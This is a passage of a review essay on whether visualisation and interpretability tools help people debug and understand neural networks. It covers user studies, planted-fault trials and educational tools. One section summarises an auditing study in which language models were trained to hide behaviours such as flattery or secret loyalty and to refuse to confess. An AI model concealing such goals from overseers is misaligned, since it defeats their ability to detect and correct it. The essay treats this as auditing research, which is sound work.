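- **Units.** Double-clicking a layer shows a selection of its units, coloured by their average activation for the classes the user has chosen, and the largest weights that connect them to the previous layer.

Users can apply tools such as histograms to elements of these diagrams. iNNspector can also colour the parts of a network by statistics such as variance and skew (how lopsided a set of values is), so users can look for unusual layers without opening each one.

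This requires storing a lot of data. Each checkpoint contains the weights, sample inputs, and every layer's activations for those inputs. For 18 models of handwritten digits with 11 checkpoints each, the checkpoints took up about 70 GB.

Spinner and colleagues present three use cases. In one, a developer needs an accurate image classifier for a device with little memory and computing power. She compares the accuracy, speed and file size of several versions, then inspects the layers of the best one. The variance in the second layer grows during training, while many values in the third stay near zero. She interprets this as a bottleneck and changes the relative sizes of the two layers.

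Another case uses a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new images from random compressed values. Training has to balance accurate reconstruction against keeping the compressed values close to a normal distribution. iNNspector shows that the variance of these values is 2.02 when reconstruction has a weight of 25 and closeness to the normal distribution has a weight of 75, and 12.38 when the weights are 90 and 10.

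In the remaining case, which involves a real bug, the developer notices a strong skew in two layers of an autoencoder, opens a histogram and sees only positive activations. The layer diagram shows that this is because the developer had accidentally added the function that replaces negative values with zero.

Four people with master's-level training in information science then tried these cases in sessions of about two hours. Two of them had taken part in the interviews that shaped the design. A researcher explained the interface and helped when they got stuck. All four completed the first two cases in 22 to 40 minutes. The fastest was the least experienced, and his analysis was less thorough than the others'.

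The case with the bug was optional, and participants received both the faulty network and a corrected version. They found the extra function by comparing the two architectures, but comparing the source code would also have revealed it. They did not notice a major improvement in the corrected version, although the paper's account of this case says retraining showed that the fix worked. Spinner and colleagues suggest that both versions produced images too blurry to show a difference.

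All four participants said that iNNspector made the data much easier to access, and three said they would probably use it in their work. But nobody did the tasks without iNNspector, so participants could compare it with their usual workflow only from memory. The study supports only the claim about usability, although the paper's abstract describes the evaluation as "proving its effectiveness and usability".

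### Data scientists who trusted misleading charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Participants used a popular interpretability tool, either a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to chart directly, or SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

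The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing data might do. This produced a spike at 38 in the chart for age, and four of the 11 participants questioned it. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

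Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important inputs look the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, about two thirds considered it ready. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on the axis meant. People with more experience of machine learning gave lower deployment ratings.

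The models in these studies were not deep networks, and every group worked with charts. The results are therefore evidence of over-trust, but they don't show that people would have done better without a tool. Kaur (2024) cites several studies of practitioners and lay users that also found misuse and over-trust.

### Can people recognise a faulty network from an explanation?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran a study using neural networks and planted faults. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, which colour each pixel by how strongly it influences the prediction. They then rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale.

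Across the three types of map, the median rating was 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 1, 2 and 1 for a network trained on wrong labels. But participants said they had rejected the second network mainly because its predictions were wrong. The maps could hardly have helped them, because the researchers found that maps for the same picture looked much alike whether the network had been trained with the right label or the wrong one.

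The maps mattered more for a network that relied on a spurious signal, such as the background behind the animal, since its predictions can look fine. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some still recommended the network.

That study had no group without maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added one. They randomly assigned 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to receive or not receive a warning about possible spurious signals. Besides attribution maps, they tested concept scores, which measure how much a named concept such as "stripes" affects a class, and lists of the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings, on the same scale:

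| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and concept scores. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated both networks equally, while those with attribution maps or concept scores rated the faulty one a point lower. Adebayo and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for, although a rating of 3 would not stop a company from selling the faulty network.

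Concept scores also require someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand, which is hard when the fault is unknown. When the team added a text tag to pictures, attribution maps often highlighted the tag even for a network that did not use it. A developer could waste time removing a harmless tag from the data.

In *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper (2024) tested displays on trojans, which are faults that someone implants to make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears. People had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped them answer more than 50% of the questions correctly. The best methods generated images from the network's internal activations. Most of the 16 attribution methods were no better at highlighting a trigger than an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without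 using the network.

### AI agents with and without internal views

Researchers can now run similar trials with AI agents in place of people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

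With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose most, to 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which another model writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Five tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

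Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate clues without helping the investigator agent. In some cases the agent rarely used the tool, failed to separate the clues from noise, or didn't use them to guess correctly. People using a crowded display could have the same problems.

Planted behaviours may even make internal tools look better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested such tools on odd behaviours that arose naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

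Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' outputs often included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Karvonen helped develop one of the tools, so the negative result is unlikely to reflect a bias against them.

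The predictors could only read activations, not change them or run the edited prompt, whereas an engineer could do all of these and see the edit's effect directly. Both experiments also used language models that were already trained, so they don't test whether internal views help an agent find an error in a training run.

### How many people would a trial need?

Suppose that programmers fix a certain bug 50% of the time, and a new display raises this to 70%. If each person tries to fix one bug, either with the display or without it, the number needed in each group is

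$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.21)}{0.04}\approx 90$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two fix rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 15 people per group, the chance would be only about 20%, so a failure to find a difference would mean very little.

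Fifteen people were enough for UMLAUT's trial partly because the effect was larger. The share of bugs that participants fixed rose from 50% to 83%. Each person also worked in both conditions, on three bugs at a time, so differences in skill mattered less. By contrast, even if all four people in a study like iNNspector's succeed at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 40% to 100%.

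AI agents make large trials much cheaper. *AuditBench* has 896 runs for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and repeating the runs cannot show whether the results hold for other behaviours.

### From a short experiment to daily work

UMLAUT's test program had fewer than 35 lines and trained in under a minute, so participants without the tool could quickly test a guess. When a run takes a week, a wrong guess wastes far more time, and a correct warning could help more than it did in the trial.

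Other differences probably favour the tool. Schoop and colleagues told participants that each program contained several bugs, whereas an engineer whose network performs poorly often doesn't know whether it has a bug or the task is just hard. The trial included no programs without bugs, so it could not measure how much time people would lose to false alarms.

Short sessions can bias the results in either direction. Three of the four iNNspector participants said they would need training to use everything it offers, so they might do better after a month, but they might also stop using it once the novelty wore off.

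A tool's developers usually also choose the bugs, tasks and comparison used to test it. The UMLAUT and iNNspector teams both evaluated their own tools. Even in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the only method that led people to reject a faulty network was one that co-author Been Kim had helped invent. The results could still be right, but they would be more convincing if another team repeated them. The comparison group in a new trial should also have an AI coding assistant, since GPT-4 found most of the planted faults in Kim and colleagues' tests just by reading the code.

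### What small studies are good for

A study with a few experts can still reveal how people use a tool and where they get stuck. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four participants will run into it, and a 97% chance with ten. Three of the four participants in iNNspector's study asked for a confusion matrix, a table showing which classes a network mistakes for which, and the team added one.

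Designers can also use such studies to correct their assumptions. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine learning practitioners as they used a new tool. The researchers wanted to know which type of display people preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to switch back and forth. Most could answer questions with the tool but struggled with some of the statistics behind it, so the researchers recommend tutorials even for experienced users. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues similarly found that people combine visual and textual explanations in no standard order, and they recommend interfaces that offer guidance.

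The remark about the spike at age 38 came from one of 11 people, too few to measure how common such over-trust is. Kaur and colleagues used their observations of this group to decide what to ask in the survey of 197.

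## Do these tools help people understand how networks learn?

Interactive displays can help beginners understand how a trained network computes its output, but there is still no good evidence that they help people understand how networks learn. Most studies measure whether people like a tool or feel they have learned from it, and few test whether people can answer new questions afterward.

### A question that tests understanding

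A student can enjoy an animation of training, feel that it makes sense, and still be unable to work out how a single weight will change.

For example, a tiny network might have one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes $h=w_1x$ and the output is $y=w_2h$. The input is $x=1$, the weights start at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, the correct output is $t=1$, and the loss is half the squared error. What are the weights after one training step with a learning rate of 0.1?

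The output is 2, which is 1 too high, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=(y-t)\,h=1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(y-t)\,w_2\,x=2$$

$w_2$ falls to 1.9 and $w_1$ to 0.8. The new output is 1.52, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.14. A student who can repeat this calculation with other numbers understands a training step. Predicting what a learning rate of 0.5 would do requires a little more understanding.

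### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground, which Google released in 2016, lets people watch a small network train in a web browser. The training data are orange and blue points on a square. The user picks the number of layers and units, the activation function and the learning rate, then presses play.

Each hidden unit appears as a small picture of the square, coloured by the unit's output at every position, so the user can watch features form. A larger picture shows the colour the network predicts at each position. If the blue points fill two opposite corners and the orange points fill the other two, no straight line separates them, so a network that receives only the two coordinates and has no hidden layer will fail. The user can then add hidden units until training succeeds.

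Users see the pictures change as the network trains, but they don't see the calculations behind those changes, such as the gradient for each weight.

### NeuroViz

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, describe a browser tool meant to show the missing steps. The user chooses a dataset, such as measurements of iris flowers from three species, or uploads a table. The network appears as circles joined by lines, with the current weight on each line. In every epoch, NeuroViz animates three stages:

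1. Green pulses travel from the inputs to the outputs, and each unit displays its activation.
2. After the program has computed the loss, red pulses travel back from the outputs, representing the gradients.
3. Each weight changes once the red pulse has reached its unit, so the user can compare the old and new values.

Equations below the network show how each output depends on the hidden units, with the current weights filled in. Hovering over any unit shows its weighted sum. The user can pause at any point. A chart tracks the loss and accuracy.

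These details could also teach mistakes. Ordinary training computes all the gradients from the old weights before changing any weights. If a tool shows the weights near the output changing first, a student may assume that backpropagation uses the new values as it continues toward the input. In the tiny network, that would give $w_1$ a gradient of 1.9 instead of 2.

The paper's sample equation has a similar problem. It applies softmax to one output's sum alone, but softmax needs the sums for all the outputs. With sums of 2, 1 and 0, the first output is 0.67. If the second sum rises to 2, the first output falls to 0.47, although its own sum hasn't changed. A comprehension test might show whether students pick up either misconception.

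### What 31 students thought of NeuroViz

Sharma and Rawassizadeh did not give such a test. They asked 31 graduate students in computer science and data science to explore seven tools for 5 to 7 minutes each, with no set tasks. All the students had learned about backpropagation in their courses. The six competing tools were TensorFlow Playground, CNN Explainer, GAN Lab (which trains a pair of networks that generate data), Netron (which draws a network's architecture), and two tools for language models, LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer.

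Students filled in the questionnaire only after using all seven tools. They had to give 20 ratings per tool, or 140 in total, for usability, workload and trust alone, so they may have relied on vague memories for some answers about the early tools.

NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 80.97 out of 100, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground, which scored 77.82, was not significant. The paper's statistics for the other comparisons need correcting because Sharma and Rawassizadeh applied the Bonferroni correction twice. This correction accounts for the higher chance of a false positive when making several comparisons. For six comparisons, researchers can either multiply each p-value by six and compare it with 0.05, or compare the original p-value with 0.05/6, about 0.0083. The two methods are equivalent, and using both meant that a result needed an uncorrected p-value below 0.0014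 to count as significant.

These are their p-values after multiplication by six, which should be compared with 0.05:

| NeuroViz compared with | Usability | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netron | 0.0023 | 0.0107 | 0.0048 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.324 |
| CNN Explainer | 0.0098 | 0.0396 | 0.435 |
| GAN Lab | 0.0005 | 0.0223 | 0.093 |
| LLM Visualization | 0.0024 | 0.0302 | 0.233 |
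| Transformer Explainer | 0.0017 | 0.0434 | 0.308 |

With a single correction, NeuroViz has a significant advantage in usability over five of the six tools, not the four the paper reports. It also has a significant advantage in workload over the same five, though the paper reports none. For trust, only the difference from Netron is significant. The mistake therefore made NeuroViz look worse than it should have.

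The comparisons with the two language-model tools are less reliable than they appear in the table. Sharma and Rawassizadeh write that every participant tried all seven tools in one session, but they say in their limitations section that they collected the data on the language-model tools in a separate phase.

Students also ranked five of the tools. NeuroViz came first for usefulness and overall performance, and TensorFlow Playground came first for clarity and trustworthiness, mostly by small margins. When asked which tool was most effective, 12 students named TensorFlow Playground, which leaves out backpropagation, and 10 named NeuroViz, which animates it.

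Of the 26 students who answered clearly, 19 said the tools had changed their view of how transparent neural networks are. Sharma and Rawassizadeh count this in favour of NeuroViz, but the question was about the tools in general, and the students had just used seven of them. One student thought "a newcomer wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on" in NeuroViz without more guidance.

### What observers saw with CNN Explainer

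For *CNN Explainer*, Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) studied learners more closely, though they did not test them either. They first interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied convolutional networks. Many respondents had found the calculations inside the layers hardest, and the most requested feature for a tool was a view of the network's structure.

CNN Explainer shows a small image classifier as rows of activation maps. Clicking a map opens an animation of the filter sliding across the picture, and another click shows the multiplication at one position with the actual numbers. Users can upload their own pictures.

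Wang and colleagues' tool shows only a network that has already been trained. They left visualizing backpropagation and training in the browser for later. One instructor said of backpropagation that "it doesn't really make sense to visualize the gradients" in this tool, and training in the browser would have been slow.

Wang and colleagues watched 16 students use CNN Explainer while thinking aloud. Average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. Students liked the animations best, but did not report understanding convolution until they had also read the annotations or opened the view that shows the numbers. Wang and colleagues suspect that an animation mainly helps people check an idea they have already formed.

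One student expected a red pepper to produce high values in the red channel, loaded a picture of one and saw that it did. This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, because the student made a prediction that could have been wrong. Another student could follow every calculation but said, "I don't know why we compute them." Even a clear display of the arithmetic may not explain its purpose.

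### What students did with The Architect

In Jubair and Yeh's spreadsheet system, *The Architect*, students can check the arithmetic of training themselves by clicking on a cell, reading its formula and tracing it back to the inputs and weights. They can also change the learning rate and compare the updates across the epoch sheets. The workbook shows matching PyTorch code beside the formulas.

The workbooks from the graduate course show some independent exploration. Several students added their own charts of activations or gradients. Many stacked several linear layers to see how values changed during backpropagation. A stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't, because

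$$W_2(W_1x)=(W_2W_1)x$$

A teacher could ask students whether their extra layers had made the network more powerful. The submitted workbooks alone can't show how many would have answered correctly.

### exploRNN: a tool that shows training, compared with text

Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) tested what students had learned with *exploRNN*, a tool that shows how recurrent networks train. These networks process a sequence one item at a time and feed part of their own output back in. exploRNN trains a small network in the browser, for example to continue a wave. Animations show the prediction, the error and backpropagation, and users can change the learning rate while they watch.

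The 37 participants came from a deep learning course and had not yet studied recurrent networks there. Bäuerle and colleagues randomly gave each participant either exploRNN or a text with the same information. A first test covered general knowledge of deep learning. Afterward, 11 open questions tested whether students could recall facts, explain ideas and apply them to new cases. One question was how to compute the loss for a network that continues poems.

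| Average score | Text | exploRNN |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, beforehand | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Recall | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Comprehension | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Applying ideas to new cases | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All questions afterward | 68.5% | 65.5% |

The text group did better at recall, with a reported p-value of 0.028. Bäuerle and colleagues apparently used a one-sided test, which isn't appropriate because they had predicted the opposite result. The reported test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.056, so the evidence that text improves recall is borderline. The text group had also reported higher motivation, although the analysis adjusts for this.

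The differences in comprehension and application were not significant, yet the abstract calls exploRNN "particularly helpful for deeper understanding". The higher score on new cases is encouraging, but it comes from only three questions. The results table also lists an impossible standard deviation of 69.5 percentage points for the text group, since scores between 0% and 100% allow at most about 51.

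Students did prefer exploRNN to the text, rating it 4.35 out of 5 compared with 3.27, and they found the material easier with it. Judged on these ratings alone, the study would have looked like a clear success.

### Transformer Explainer: better answers than after a video

The most favourable result comes from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tool that does not show training. It displays GPT-2, a small, older language model, running in the browser. Users type their own text, follow it through the layers, and change settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token.

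Cho and colleagues randomly assigned ninety people who knew little about generative AI to study the tool, a popular blog post or a popular video series for up to 45 minutes. Participants then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. The tool's users got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). The tests were one-sided, but the p-values stay below 0.05 when doubled.

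People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers' scores. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details in the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth story can create an "illusory understanding".

Cho and colleagues removed 38 of the study's original 128 participants for failing checks of attention and honesty, including anyone who had spent five minutes or less on the material. A dull text may lose more of its weaker readers this way than an enjoyable tool does, which would make the remaining groups less comparable. The quiz came straight after the session, so it didn't measure what people remembered a week later.

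Even so, this is good evidence that an interactive display can teach beginners how a trained network works, but none of the questions were about how GPT-2 learned its weights.

### Why feeling and knowing come apart

Research on explanations of AI models has also found a gap between how well people understand a system and how well they think they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate their understanding of a complex system and lose confidence when they have to apply it. The survey also cites a study in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's answers without making them feel that they understood more.

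A clear picture may even add to people's misunderstanding. In the experiment in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants had a good understanding of what the easiest explanations showed but did badly on questions about what those explanations left out. One of the easy formats was a picture of a model's decision surface, which is also TensorFlow Playground's main display. Someone looking at its coloured square might assume that the pattern continues beyond the edge, where the network had no training data.

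Such overconfidence isn't limited to beginners, as the data scientists who trusted misleading charts showed.

### Watching or doing?

Computer science teachers faced this question decades ago with animations of ordinary algorithms, such as sorting a list. *Algorithm Visualization*, a review of the field, reports that students consistently liked the animations, but that some experiments found better learning and others found no significant difference. Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko reviewed 24 experiments in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (2002), and more than 40% had no significant result. How students used a visualisation seemed to affect their learning more than its content did.

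Byrne (1999) describes an earlier experiment in which an animation helped students who entered their own data but not students who watched it run on prepared data. One reason may be that beginners don't yet know what the moving shapes stand for, but those who choose the data at least know what went in. *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids* (Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor, 2001) discusses beginners' difficulty in knowing what the shapes represent.

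Later researchers ranked activities from lowest to highest: viewing an animation, answering questions about it, changing its input, and constructing one. Pressing play in NeuroViz is viewing, and raising the learning rate is changing. A student who designs a network in The Architect comes close to constructing. However, experiments that tested whether each level teaches more than the one below have had mixed results. In *Effect of active learning using program visualization in technology-constrained college classrooms*, students who predicted what a program would do were more engaged than those who only watched. They also felt that they learned more, but the same feeling misled the video viewers.

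People don't always use a tool's interactive controls. In *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?*, Kahng and Chau analysed the clicks of 6,828 visitors to GAN Lab. Only 1,239 clicked at least 25 times, and 27% of those changed a setting such as the learning rate during training. In a separate observational study of six users, some were not sure what to try.

### What this means for designers

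The evidence favours giving learners a task along with the display. Google's machine learning course does this with TensorFlow Playground, asking learners to try several learning rates and compare the results. Cho and colleagues added a step-by-step guide to Transformer Explainer after early users struggled to get started, and participants in the later study rated the guide the most helpful feature. In two experiments with a sorting algorithm, *Effective Features of Algorithm Visualizations* found that control over the pace mattered most, and that data chosen to cover the special cases also helped.

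A tool like NeuroViz could combine these ideas in an exercise with the tiny network:

1. Show the forward pass and stop. Ask which weight will change more, and in which direction.
2. Let the learner run the backward pass and compare the gradients of 2 and 1 with the prediction.
3. Reset the weights and ask whether a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the loss faster than 0.1.
4. Run the step. The weights become 0 and 1.5, the output jumps from 2 to 0, and the loss is still 0.5, because the output is now as far below the target as it was above it.
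5. A week later, ask similar questions about a different network, without the tool.

The third question is useful because a learner who has only memorised "a higher learning rate means faster learning" will get it wrong. The exercise could also be the basis of a trial in which one group makes the predictions, a second watches the same steps without being asked anything, and a third reads a worked example. If the first group did better than the second on the later questions, the benefit would come from predicting. If both did better than the third, some of the benefit would come from the animation.
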